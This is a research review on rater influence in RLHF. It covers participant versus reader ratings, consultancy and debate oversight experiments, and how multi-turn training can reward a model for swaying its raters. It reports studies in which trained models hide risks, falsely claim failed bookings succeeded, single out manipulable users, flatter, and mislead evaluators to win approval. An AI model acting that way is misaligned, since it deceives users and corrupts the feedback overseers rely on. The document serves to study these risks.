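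To measure k directly, researchers would need people with different histories to judge the same pair of replies. Community Alignment comes close, because groups of its raters judged identical replies. But Zhang and colleagues had annotators write their own prompts from the second turn onwards, so raters saw identical replies only at the start of their conversations, before the model could influence them.

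## Do people who took part in a conversation judge it differently from people who only read it?

Researchers can look for the influence of a conversation by comparing participants' ratings with those of people who only read the transcript. If both groups answer the same questions about the same text and consistently disagree, the difference must come from taking part or from who the people are. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) made this comparison in *Online vs Offline* and found large differences, which are the most direct evidence on premise 3. It is much harder to tell which group judged better.

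### The same conversations, rated twice

Svikhnushina and Pu started from 1,920 conversations that an earlier project had collected. Each crowdworker received an emotion and a description of a situation, positive in half the cases and negative in the rest. They played someone in that situation for six turns with each of four chatbots, all far weaker than today's assistants. Then they rated the chatbot's politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and how much sense it made on five-point scales, and the whole conversation on a three-point scale.

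In October 2023, Svikhnushina and Pu paid three other crowdworkers to read each transcript and answer the same questions. They rejected about a quarter of the completed assignments because the workers had worked too quickly or contradicted themselves.

The readers' scores for individual conversations correlated weakly with the participants', at 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. The readers also hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

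Different factors also affected the two groups' overall ratings. The table shows the strength of each factor's effect as an F statistic, which is close to 1 when a factor has no effect.

| Factor | Participants | Outside readers |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot it was | 257.9 | 85.1 |
| Whether the situation was positive or negative | 43.2 | 0.9 |
| Whether the effect of the situation differed between chatbots | 9.8 | 1.4 |

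All three effects are statistically significant for the participants, but only the first is significant for the readers. Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that readers miss real qualities of a conversation, and they recommend asking the people who took part.

The two groups' average scores for the chatbots matched much more closely, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between their rankings was lower, at 0.61, and could be due to chance because there were so few averages. So a developer comparing two very different chatbots could probably ask either group which is better. The disagreement matters more for training a reward model, which learns from individual labels.

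### Better informed, or influenced?

There is a good case for trusting the participants' ratings. *Authors Should Annotate* (2025) argues that people who label someone else's text do not know what the writer was thinking. A reply to someone who has lost a job may seem kind to a reader but miss what upset that person. If the four chatbots handled happy situations better than sad ones, or the reverse, participants may have noticed a difference that readers missed.

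But participants may also have rated the conversations differently because the conversations affected them. Someone who has spent six turns acting out a loss may be in a worse mood by the time they fill in the questionnaire, and someone whose chatbot was warm may feel some goodwill towards it. Readers would be less affected in both ways, so their ratings would not depend on the emotional setting.

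Both explanations predict a weak correlation and an effect of emotional setting that appears only in participants' ratings. Researchers would need to know the correct score for each conversation to choose between them, and a chat about an imaginary loss has no correct score. The participants were also role-playing, so they had less private knowledge than someone describing a real problem.

Random noise explains some of the disagreement. If the researchers averaged three readers who agree as little as these did, the averages would have a reliability of about 0.27 and could not correlate above about 0.52 even with a perfect measure of quality. Allowing for this raises the correlation of 0.32 to about 0.6. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the missing effect of emotional setting. The effect of the chatbot was about a third as strong in the readers' ratings as in the participants'. If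 the effect of the setting had shrunk by the same proportion, it would have been easy to detect, with an F statistic of about 14. The actual F statistic was 0.9.

Svikhnushina and Pu also had GPT-4 rate the transcripts, and its scores correlated with the participants' at 0.58. GPT-4 hadn't taken part either, so much of what the participants responded to must have been visible in the text. This weakens the claim that only a participant can judge a conversation. It doesn't rule out that the conversation influenced the participants, because a model may be able to predict from a transcript which replies will charm people.

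### Outside readers aren't neutral either

Outside readers' ratings have their own problems and don't provide an uninfluenced baseline. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The readers took the point of view of the person looking for a film and scored 18 qualities, including accuracy, trust and rapport. After removing seven careless workers, the researchers had 1,053 sets of ratings from 117 people.

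Most of the 18 scores rose and fell together. Readers who found a conversation satisfying usually also reported trusting the recommender and intending to follow its advice, and scores for accuracy, usefulness and ease of use were closely linked too. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which one overall impression determines many separate ratings. An outside reader of the saver's conversation might likewise be influenced without talking to the model, marking the tax advice as accurate because the whole exchange reads well.

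Readers' ratings of rapport and humanness were distinct from their general impression but unreliable. With about five readers per conversation, average scores had a reliability of 0.69 for accuracy, 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for humanness. The single-reader figures imply that reaching 0.75 would take seven readers for accuracy and about 22 for humanness. Outside readers are therefore least reliable on the social qualities through which a model might win a participant over. The study had no ratings from participants, so it can't show whether their judgments have the same halo effect.

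Readers also disagree about much shorter texts. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019), crowdworkers who compared single chatbot replies often disagreed, and the researchers called such comparisons noisy and unreliable. They pointed out that a person who sees only one reply cannot judge how varied a chatbot's replies are. Taking part in a conversation has a real advantage here, because by the sixth turn a person has seen enough replies to judge their variety.

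The 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers comes from a similar comparison, because the crowdworkers had held the conversations they judged. Taking part may have lowered the agreement, but the researchers probably also knew more about language models and cared about different things, and many pairs of replies were close in quality. Ordinary mistakes alone could produce this figure, since two people who each pick the better of two replies 75 or 76 per cent of the time will agree on about 63 per cent of pairs if their mistakes are unrelated.

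### Ratings compared with correct answers

Tasks with correct answers provide a firmer standard than another person's opinion. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) collected 1,015 sessions in which people used one of four language models for five tasks. They compared users' reports of the experience with measures that did not depend on the users' opinions. In the crossword task, players found a model more helpful than their puzzle accuracy would suggest.

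This would happen if using a model makes people overrate it. But players could also value help that did not lead to a correct answer, such as a definition that ruled out a wrong word, or enjoy having company. Players also rarely know how well they would have done alone. Lee and colleagues compared the players' ratings with their puzzle scores, so the result cannot show whether someone who only read the same sessions would have rated the model lower.

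In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered hard questions with help from a model. On questions of factual knowledge, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were significantly less likely to answer correctly than those who stopped after one. The same pattern appeared in a replication. However, people chose how long to talk, as they did on Compar:IA, so harder questions may have led to both the extra turns and the wrong answers.

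### Questioning a consultant, or reading the exchange

Experiments on supervising unreliable experts avoid much of this problem by assigning the conditions at random. In a set-up called consultancy, a judge chooses between two answers and can question one expert, the consultant. The researchers assign the consultant an answer to defend, which is wrong half of the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since one person has to judge claims by an expert who may be misleading them. The paper compares it with debate, in which two experts defend opposite answers.

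The questions were about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. The consultant could read them and show the judges short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges chose when to stop, which was after about four rounds on average. They picked the right answer in 74 per cent of sessions with human consultants and 80 per cent with GPT-4. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judges 40 per cent of the time. With GPT-4, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent).

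All of these judges questioned the consultant themselves. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also tested judges who only read. It used the same kind of story questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the consultant and 21 trained human judges. In the interactive version, the judge questioned the consultant between its arguments. In the static version, another copy of GPT-4 Turbo asked the questions, and the judge read the finished exchange before choosing an answer.

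Khan and colleagues found that judges were right in 78 per cent of consultancies, with no significant difference between those who had asked the questions and those who had only read. In debates, both groups were right 88 per cent of the time. This is the best evidence that taking part does not in itself make people worse judges.

But the judges who only read did not see the conversations that the other judges had held. Those other judges may have asked better questions than GPT-4 Turbo did, which would help them, but also been more swayed by the answers, which would hurt them, and the two effects could have cancelled out. A real difference of seven percentage points could also easily have gone undetected, because there were only about 240 consultancies of each kind.

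The judges were also more alert than most raters because they knew that the consultant would defend a false answer half of the time, whereas a rater generally expects an assistant to try to help. Even so, Khan and colleagues attributed 14 per cent of the wrong verdicts in consultancies to judges going along with the consultant despite having no plausible evidence. In 74 per cent, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The saver would fail in the same way if she never asked about tax.

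Two later experiments compared consultancy and debate again, using real-world questions on which judges had beliefs of their own. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Among judges whose views matched the scientific consensus, accuracy fell after consultancy and rose after debate. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident, whether or not they were right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert, and found no gain from consultancy.

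| Experiment | Expert | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Humans | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges with mainstream views | AI models | 56%, down from 63% | 71%, up from 64% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49%, down from 51% | 58%, up from 41% |

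Judges in the story experiments did much better after hearing one side than after hearing nothing. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time, though on a different set of questions. Verified quotations probably explain the improvement, since even a dishonest consultant had to show the judge some genuine text. Claude Opus 4.5 had no hidden story to quote from, so the judges had little except its arguments to judge by. The same is true of most raters unless they look things up. Neither of the later experiments compared judges who asked questions with judges who only read, so Khan and colleagues' finding on that point has not yet been replicated with people.

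Work with AI judges suggests that further turns can help as well as harm. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reran consultancy with AI judges and warned that training on their verdicts could amplify a consultant's errors. When Khan and colleagues extended consultancies with AI judges to up to six rounds, accuracy rose and consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive. They suspect that repeated questioning made the judge less inclined to agree. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges' error rates were 5 to 7 percentage points lower when they read a model's defence of its puzzle answers than when they saw the answers alone. The researchers also found that one-sided text can lend support to a bad answer or push a judge towards agreement.

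### What people learn from earlier conversations

The study closest to the opening case, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), compares live conversations with written hints on questions with correct answers. Participants answered 30 two-option puzzles about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the puzzles with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The model followed instructions to defend a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it was always right, always wrong or right half of the time. The fifth tested how much participants then relied on it.

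When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time if it had been right before and 21 per cent if it had been wrong. Without this feedback, participants did not learn to distrust the model after four conversations in which it defended false answers. It then persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent when it had been right before, and the difference was not significant.

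Raters seldom learn whether their choices were correct, so the version without feedback is closer to their situation. That version suggests that the saver might not grow suspicious of a model that had misled her several times. People relied on the model heavily from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong, so the results don't support the idea that trust builds with use.

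A model's record of correct answers can also mislead raters. In the first experiment, where participants received feedback, some heard the model argue for a false answer in the fifth conversation. Their confidence moved 46 points towards that answer if the model had been right four times before, and 23 points if it had been right only twice. These figures come from only 24 and 21 students, respectively. Over many questions, trusting a source with a good record would still make a rater more accurate.

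In another experiment, some participants saw only a hint, a line of text giving the assistant's answer, instead of having a conversation. Conversations were much more persuasive than hints. The hints contained no reasons, so the difference could come from the arguments in the conversation, from the exchange itself, or from both. A group that read other people's conversations would have helped to separate these causes.

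### An experiment with three groups

Researchers could test whether taking part in a conversation biases people's judgment or improves it by having three people judge the same pair of replies, one of which is known to be correct. The first person would talk with a model about an assigned question and then choose between the replies. The second would read that conversation and make the same choice. The third would see only the last message and the two replies. In the tax example, all three would choose between the schedule of penalty-free withdrawals and the correction.

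| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| All three groups are equally accurate | The history did not affect accuracy on average |
| Participants do worse than both other groups | Taking part distorted their choices, though the text alone did not |
| Participants and readers do equally badly, and worse than people without the history | The text misleads anyone who sees it |
| Participants and readers do equally well, and better than people without the history | The history provides useful context |
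| Participants do better than both other groups | Taking part gives an insight that a transcript does not |
| Readers do better than both other groups | The text is informative, but taking part cancels the benefit |

The second result would support premise 3 most clearly, and replacing participants with outside readers would help only in that case. The third would also support the premise, but outside readers would be no better than participants.

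Participants and readers could be equally accurate on average even if the conversation swayed the participants. Suppose readers choose correctly 70 per cent of the time whatever the model said earlier, while participants choose correctly 85 per cent of the time when the model's earlier statements were true and 55 per cent when they were false. With equal numbers of true and false cases, participants would also average 70 per cent. The experiment therefore needs two versions of each conversation, one where the model states the tax rule correctly and one where it gets it wrong. If participants favour the reply that fits the earlier conversation in both versions, they have been influenced. If they pick the correct reply more often than readers in both, they have gained some insight.

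The researchers should assign the question, because a participant with her own problem may have good reasons for a choice that looks wrong to others. The last message also has to make sense by itself, or the third group will fail simply because they don't know what it refers to. Readers would need enough time and pay to study the conversation properly, because comparing participants with hurried readers would make the participants' judgment look better than it is.

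Such a study would have to be fairly large. If each person makes one choice, detecting a fall in accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent would take about 350 people in each group for each version of the conversation. Detecting a fall to 65 per cent would take nearly 1,400.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared all three groups in this way, but Jones and colleagues have produced much of the material needed. They released the transcripts of their conversations, and 90 students had already answered the same puzzles without help, averaging 47 per cent correct. Researchers could show the transcripts to new people and have them answer the puzzles. This would test what people believe after a conversation. To test their labels, researchers would also need to have them choose between two fixed replies.

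## When training rewards influence on the rater

A model learns to influence raters only if training rewards it for doing so (premise 4). Whether training does this depends largely on whether a reply gets credit for later ratings. In ordinary preference training, each reply gets credit only for its own score. Some newer methods score a whole conversation, so a reply in turn one can earn credit for a rating in turn four.

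### Credit for one reply at a time

Lambert explains that when developers split a conversation into separate training examples, one for each choice, they mask the earlier turns from the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The model still receives those turns as context but isn't trained to produce them.

Bai and colleagues trained their assistant in a similar way. They took prompts from the crowdworkers' comparisons, had the model write a new reply to each, and used the reward model's score for that reply as the reward. The model in training could not change the conversation history, because an earlier model had already written the assistant's side of it. The score also did not depend on anything that might have followed the new reply.

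The false answer to the saver in turn one therefore gets no reward for making the schedule in turn three look sensible, but it can still raise the schedule's reward. If raters who have read the false tax rule tend to choose schedules based on it, the reward model learns to score such schedules highly when the rule appears earlier in the conversation. The assistant learns to go along with mistakes that are already there. This probably affected a minority of Anthropic's training, since a language model wrote 369,000 of the 506,000 prompts by imitating human queries, and no rater formed a belief while writing those.

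Training on later turns may also change how a model behaves in the first, because the same network writes every reply. If training rewards it for repeating a false rule confidently in turn three, it may become more confident in turn one too. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits learned in one of their simulated settings often appeared in others. So although turn-by-turn credit removes the direct reward for preparing a rater, a model could still learn to do this as a side effect.

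### A two-turn example

Suppose the saver's conversation has only two turns. In the first, the assistant either explains the 10 per cent tax or says that withdrawals are penalty-free. In the second, it either writes the schedule of penalty-free withdrawals or gives sound advice, correcting its first answer if that was false.

The scores below are invented. The true first answer scores 1.0 and the false one 0.6, so about 60% of raters would choose the true one if they saw both. In the second turn, sound advice scores 0.8. The schedule scores 0 with a rater who knows about the tax and 1.5 with one who believes the false rule.

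| First reply | Second reply | Score in turn one | Score in turn two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Sound advice | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| True | Schedule | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| False | Correction | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| False | Schedule | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

With turn-by-turn credit, the assistant learns to give the true answer first, because 1.0 is more than 0.6. It also learns to write the schedule whenever the history already contains the false rule, because 1.5 is more than 0.8. So it tells the truth in conversations it starts, but goes along with the error when an earlier model got the tax wrong.

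If the reward is the total for the conversation, the best policy is to give the false answer and then the schedule. The false answer lowers the reward in turn one by 0.4 but lets the assistant earn 0.7 more in turn two. This policy is best only if the false belief adds more than 1.2 to the schedule's score. If it adds less, honesty earns more under both schemes.

The total also includes any goodwill the first answer creates. If a warm opening raises every later score by 0.3, training on the total rewards that gain, but turn-by-turn training ignores it. Ratings on a fixed scale, such as a score out of ten, include the gain, but it cancels out when a rater compares two replies after the same history.

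Influence increases the reward even more when the rater scores the whole conversation at the end. By then she believes the false rule, so she may also rate the first answer higher. If the belief adds 1.5 to the score of each reply, the dishonest conversation gets 3.6, and it beats the honest one whenever the belief adds more than 0.6 per reply. This is a small version of the case in which Carroll and colleagues had Bob give all his ratings in his final state of mind.

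### Why looking further ahead can help or harm

Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises its reward changes how the person's judgements develop, compared with a system that does nothing. They prove that this incentive must appear under certain conditions when people rate each moment as they experience it. If a system can permanently change a person and then earn a higher average reward than it ever could without the change, influence becomes the best policy once the system plans far enough ahead, because the later gains eventually exceed any reward lost at first.

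A short horizon rules out plans that take several steps, but it does not remove every incentive to influence people. The paper's example is a recommender system that can show clickbait, which wins a click at once but makes the reader trust the recommendations less afterwards. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses the clickbait, while one that looks further may avoid it. The researchers list RLHF for language models among the methods that may resemble this one-step case, so training on single replies does not guarantee that a model avoids the problem.

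In the saver's conversation, extending the reward over more turns could encourage or discourage the false answer. Extending it from one turn to two made the false answer worthwhile. Extending it until the saver receives a $2,000 tax bill might reverse that, because a rating of −3 at that point would reduce the total from 2.1 to −0.9. But a paid rater usually finishes the task long before any bill arrives, and if she made up the question, there will be no bill.

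### Training on whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Lang, Calandriello and colleagues developed a way to train on choices between two complete conversations that start from the same prompt. They argue that labels for single turns can be misleading. For example, a clarifying question may look worse than a direct answer until the rater sees how the assistant uses the user's reply.

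Their method gives each reply a value based on how the conversation is likely to end. With h for the history and y for the reply, it is roughly

Q(h, y) = E[P(the finished conversation beats a fresh one) | h, y] − penalty

E is the average over the ways the conversation might continue, and P is the probability that a judge prefers the resulting conversation. The penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The fresh conversation starts again from the opening prompt, without the history h, so a reply that makes the judge more generous towards everything that follows has a higher value.

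In one experiment, one model played a teacher and another played a student, and Google's Gemini Ultra chose the better of two lessons. Teachers trained on whole lessons beat teachers trained turn by turn in 55 per cent of comparisons when the model had 770 million parameters, and in 82 per cent when it had 3 billion. Developers have good reason to train on whole conversations, because some effects of an early reply only appear later.

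In a second experiment, which comes closer to influence, a model played a car dealer trying to get the highest price from a simulated customer. A very high opening price can look like a poor reply but still lead to a better sale. A dealer trained only on which of two conversations ended in a higher price scored 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 scored by a dealer trained directly on prices. Choices between conversations can thus be enough to teach a model to bargain over several turns. But the customer did not judge the dealer, whereas a participant rater judges a conversation they took part in.

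*Beyond Single-Turn*, a 2025 survey of multi-turn interaction, describes a wider move towards training on entire conversations. Much of this work replaces people with simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) had an assistant hold conversations of up to five turns with a simulated user. Two other models scored each conversation, and training made replies from the higher-scoring conversations more likely.

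They then asked 283 people to talk with the assistants and choose between them. An assistant trained with a simulator built from real users' messages won 58 per cent of comparisons against its original version. On a separate benchmark, it became clearer and more specific, but its numerical accuracy did not change significantly. Training on whole conversations can therefore make people prefer a model without making its figures more reliable. People may simply prefer the trained assistant because it communicates better. The conversations were scored by outside models that were given the simulated user's goal, so winning the user over would do less to raise the assistant's score.

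*MIMESIS* (2026) also trains an assistant on complete simulated conversations and excludes the user's messages from the loss, much like the masking that Lambert describes. The reward for the conversation still reaches the assistant's earlier replies, so an early reply can get credit for a later result. Masking alone does not prevent this because it only determines which text the model learns to write.

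*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the closest match to a rater who takes part in the conversation. In one version of its training, the simulated user rates each reply, and the assistant's reward is the average of those ratings over the conversation. A first reply that makes the simulated user easier to please would raise every later rating, and so raise the average. Another version uses an outside judge, which would weaken the incentive to influence the user in this way. Researchers could compare assistants trained each way to test whether training on the user's own ratings makes them more manipulative.

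### A reward model for persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes a system optimised explicitly for influence. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations with the same model to predict, from an unfinished conversation, how far the person's belief would move. At each turn, a persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted change. Because the prediction was of the eventual change in belief, the program could favour a reply for its later effects.

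The method added 2.32 points of persuasion on the 100-point scale with two open models from Meta's Llama family. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With the leading companies' own models, the method made no difference in one experiment and added 0.80 points in another, for an average of 0.63. The researchers suggest that those models wrote replies too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

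The selected replies from the Llama models also contained about one more factual claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. The program selected the replies most likely to persuade, and these happened to be slightly less accurate, although it was not instructed to prefer false claims.

However, the experiment targeted persuasion rather than approval. A reward model trained on raters' choices would favour persuasive replies only if raters also preferred them. The link between persuasion and preference may be weak, since people who talked about feminism with GPT-4o found its three versions about equally persuasive, although one had changed opinions much more. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can learn to recognise influence and select for it, but not that ordinary preference labels teach it to do so.

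In the same paper, GPT-4o's March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version when both were instructed to persuade, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, since the two versions were about equal in scale. Outsiders don't know what that training involved, so raters' choices may have had little to do with the difference. But a model can evidently become much more persuasive between releases.

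### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, for user approval. Other models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ratings in each conversation, took the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and trained the model to write more replies like those in the good examples. They then repeated the process with the new model. The training reinforced every reply in a top conversation, including early ones that had only helped raise a later rating.

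One of their settings has almost the same structure as the two-turn example. A user asks whether to try something risky, such as online bingo as a way to relax after work. The simulated user reads the model's reply and decides whether to do it. Users who go ahead have a good experience and may rate later replies more highly, so the model can raise its ratings by encouraging them. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. The researchers had built this reward into the simulation and call the set-up unrealistic. The result shows that a model can learn to use one reply to raise the rating of a later one when this is possible, but not how often it is possible with real raters.

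In a second setting, the model tried to book a flight or a hotel and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking. When the researchers used another model to remove bad conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but discouraged bookings more often, which was harder to detect.

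The conversation also gave the model information about the user. In one test, half the simulated users were easy to manipulate and half were not. Both kinds began with the same message, so the model could tell them apart only by talking with them. After training, 75 per cent of its conversations with the easily manipulated users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with the others.

Williams and colleagues point out that in paid labelling, a model usually knows nothing about the annotators who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on most of them. They make an exception for annotators who talk with the model themselves, as in Anthropic's procedure. The saver's messages reveal her age, her debts and how little she knows about the tax. The model gets no such information about an outside reader, who sends it no messages.

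Paid labelling is safer in other ways. Anthropic's crowdworkers compared replies turn by turn, so an early reply got no direct credit for later approval. The company also told them to choose honest answers. Williams and colleagues did not test real people, and their training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm than training on one or two steps. They cite a user study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. That study's setting is closer to paid rating, but the problem it found does not depend on a long conversation.

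The usual safeguards might not prevent or detect such behaviour. Adding preference data from Anthropic's project to each round of training reduced it only slightly, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. When only 2 per cent of users were easy to manipulate, the trained model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before.

### What the GPT-4o update adds

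The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also thinks ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence of a general effect.

These users were participant raters, but a thumbs-up rates one reply alone, so any goodwill from earlier turns counts towards the rating. If a paid rater compared two replies from the same model, much of that goodwill would apply to both and cancel out. Paid raters are also told to look for honesty, while users click when they feel like it. The update is therefore stronger evidence about ratings from the public than about paid comparisons.

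It also doesn't show that the model learned to prepare users for later ratings. As OpenAI describes its training, the model writes responses to a prompt, and those responses are rated using reward signals. Flattery can get a thumbs-up immediately, without a multi-turn plan. Neither of the company's accounts separates long conversations from short ones, so outsiders can't tell whether earlier turns made the ratings less reliable.

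OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this should help with flattery that, like clickbait, people enjoy at first and later find tiresome. The change could make matters worse if the model can change users so that they stay satisfied with poorer answers.

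### New models for the same raters

Developers often train a model, collect new labels on its replies and train again. Lambert says a typical contract with a data vendor lasts about six weeks, with a new batch of labels each week, and that labels work best on replies from the current family of models. Influence on raters can then build up across versions as well as within a conversation.

Bai and colleagues repeated this cycle roughly weekly for about five weeks. They trained an assistant, gave it to their crowdworkers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and assistants on the mixture. Many of the same crowdworkers took part throughout, because the company had selected a group and kept working with them.

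The main purpose was to correct errors in the reward models, which become less reliable as an assistant learns to get very high scores. If the assistant finds a trick that fools the reward model but not the crowdworkers, they will reject it, and the next reward model can learn from their choices. The cycle works less well when the trick also fools the crowdworkers. If one version has taught them to expect every answer to be a numbered checklist, they will prefer checklists from the next version, and their labels will train the next reward model to favor checklists too.

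Raters' preferences can drift from one round of training to the next even if no model plans it. Each model is trained to maximise a fixed reward model, so it isn't rewarded for changing how people will judge its successor, but it still affects the people who supply the next set of labels. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining the reward model may not undo such a change, since people whose preferences have shifted may express the new ones again.

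Anthropic's researchers found smaller gaps between some models' Elo scores than in an earlier project. They thought the main reason was a change in how they generated replies, but suggested that weeks of talking mostly with better models might also have affected ratings by changing the crowdworkers' expectations. The second explanation might fit this account, but it is not evidence of harmful influence, because higher expectations could make the crowdworkers' judgements more accurate.

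The cycle also made raters' choices closer, and close choices are easier for influence to reverse. The final reward model predicted 74 per cent of crowdworkers' choices between replies from the original assistant, but only 67 per cent of their choices between replies from the retrained assistants.

Retraining clearly produced models that crowdworkers liked. In a controlled test by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers preferred an assistant trained on an even mixture of data from all three stages to one trained on the same number of comparisons from the original data alone. But people from the same workforce had supplied the training labels, so the preferred assistant may have adapted to tastes that its predecessors had created. Raters who had never used the earlier versions could have helped to distinguish this from real progress.

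### Choosing a winner by votes

Choosing a model by votes can favour influence even if no one trains on the votes. Suppose a developer makes 16 versions of a model and releases the one that wins the most votes. The versions differ by chance in the quality of their answers and in how much they influence voters. If quality accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in their scores and influence for the other 10, and the two are unrelated, the winner will on average be about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in quality and nearly 0.6 in influence. If the developer bases the next 16 versions on that winner, influence can increase again.

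Training on a reward uses a gradient to adjust the model toward a higher score. Selecting among versions of a model can favor influence on the rater without a gradient, as long as the versions differ in this influence and it helps a version win.

When a person holds parallel conversations with different models and votes at the end, the vote reflects everything each model has said. Such votes can reintroduce credit for whole conversations into a system that otherwise trains one reply at a time. A model benefits if its first answer made its later ones look better, even if its developer gave that first answer no credit in training. The effect is smaller when most votes follow a single turn, as on Arena, and when all the candidates continue from the same history.

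OpenAI made a selection of this kind when it decided to launch the GPT-4o update based on users' ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the new model. It has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the results from users look good.

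## Are single-response labels free of persuasion, and what can collection designs change?

A single reply can persuade a rater, so premise 5 is false if it means that single-response labels are free of persuasion. In the British experiments, a 200-word message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, so single-response labelling could remove only the remaining third. It also loses information that only a conversation provides. Other ways of collecting labels might reduce the influence while losing less information, but researchers have tested few of them on raters.

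### Persuasion within one reply

A confident tone can make mistakes harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers who checked the replies for errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive replies. Cautious replies contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones by the researchers' count, but crowdworkers thought they contained more.

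A separate group scored the replies for overall quality, and their scores had a 0.68 correlation with assertiveness. Good replies may sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that tone raised the scores. But Hosking and colleagues also found that factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. The fluency of the false answer in the opening case makes its error harder to notice, and a rater who does notice may not penalise it much.

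Length and layout can also sway raters, although Lambert considers these biases easier to detect and correct in training than sycophancy. Noisy labels can make length bias worse. As Wu corrupted more labels, the correlation between reply length and reward-model score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent corrupted.

A short argument can change people's judgements even on questions of common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people read a few sentences by GPT-4o for or against an answer, then rate how plausible the answer was on a five-point scale. They used 100 questions from two collections, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and compared the ratings with earlier ones from other people who had seen no argument. Arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings by 0.47 and 0.45 points in the two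 collections, while arguments against correct answers lowered theirs by 1.39 and 1.08.

Without arguments, correct answers to the social questions averaged nearly 1.8 points higher than wrong ones. Correct answers that GPT-4o had argued against averaged 2.72, and wrong answers that it had argued for averaged 2.81. Nobody rated the two side by side, and GPT-4o was told to argue, so an ordinary reply may have less effect. Still, a few sentences erased a clear difference in ratings, even with no earlier conversation.

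### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training strengthens this kind of persuasion. In a reading task, people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right. They could see the story, the model's choice and its argument. In a programming task, people had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. Participants earned more for correct judgements.

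The table compares their judgements of models before and after RLHF. The last two columns cover questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
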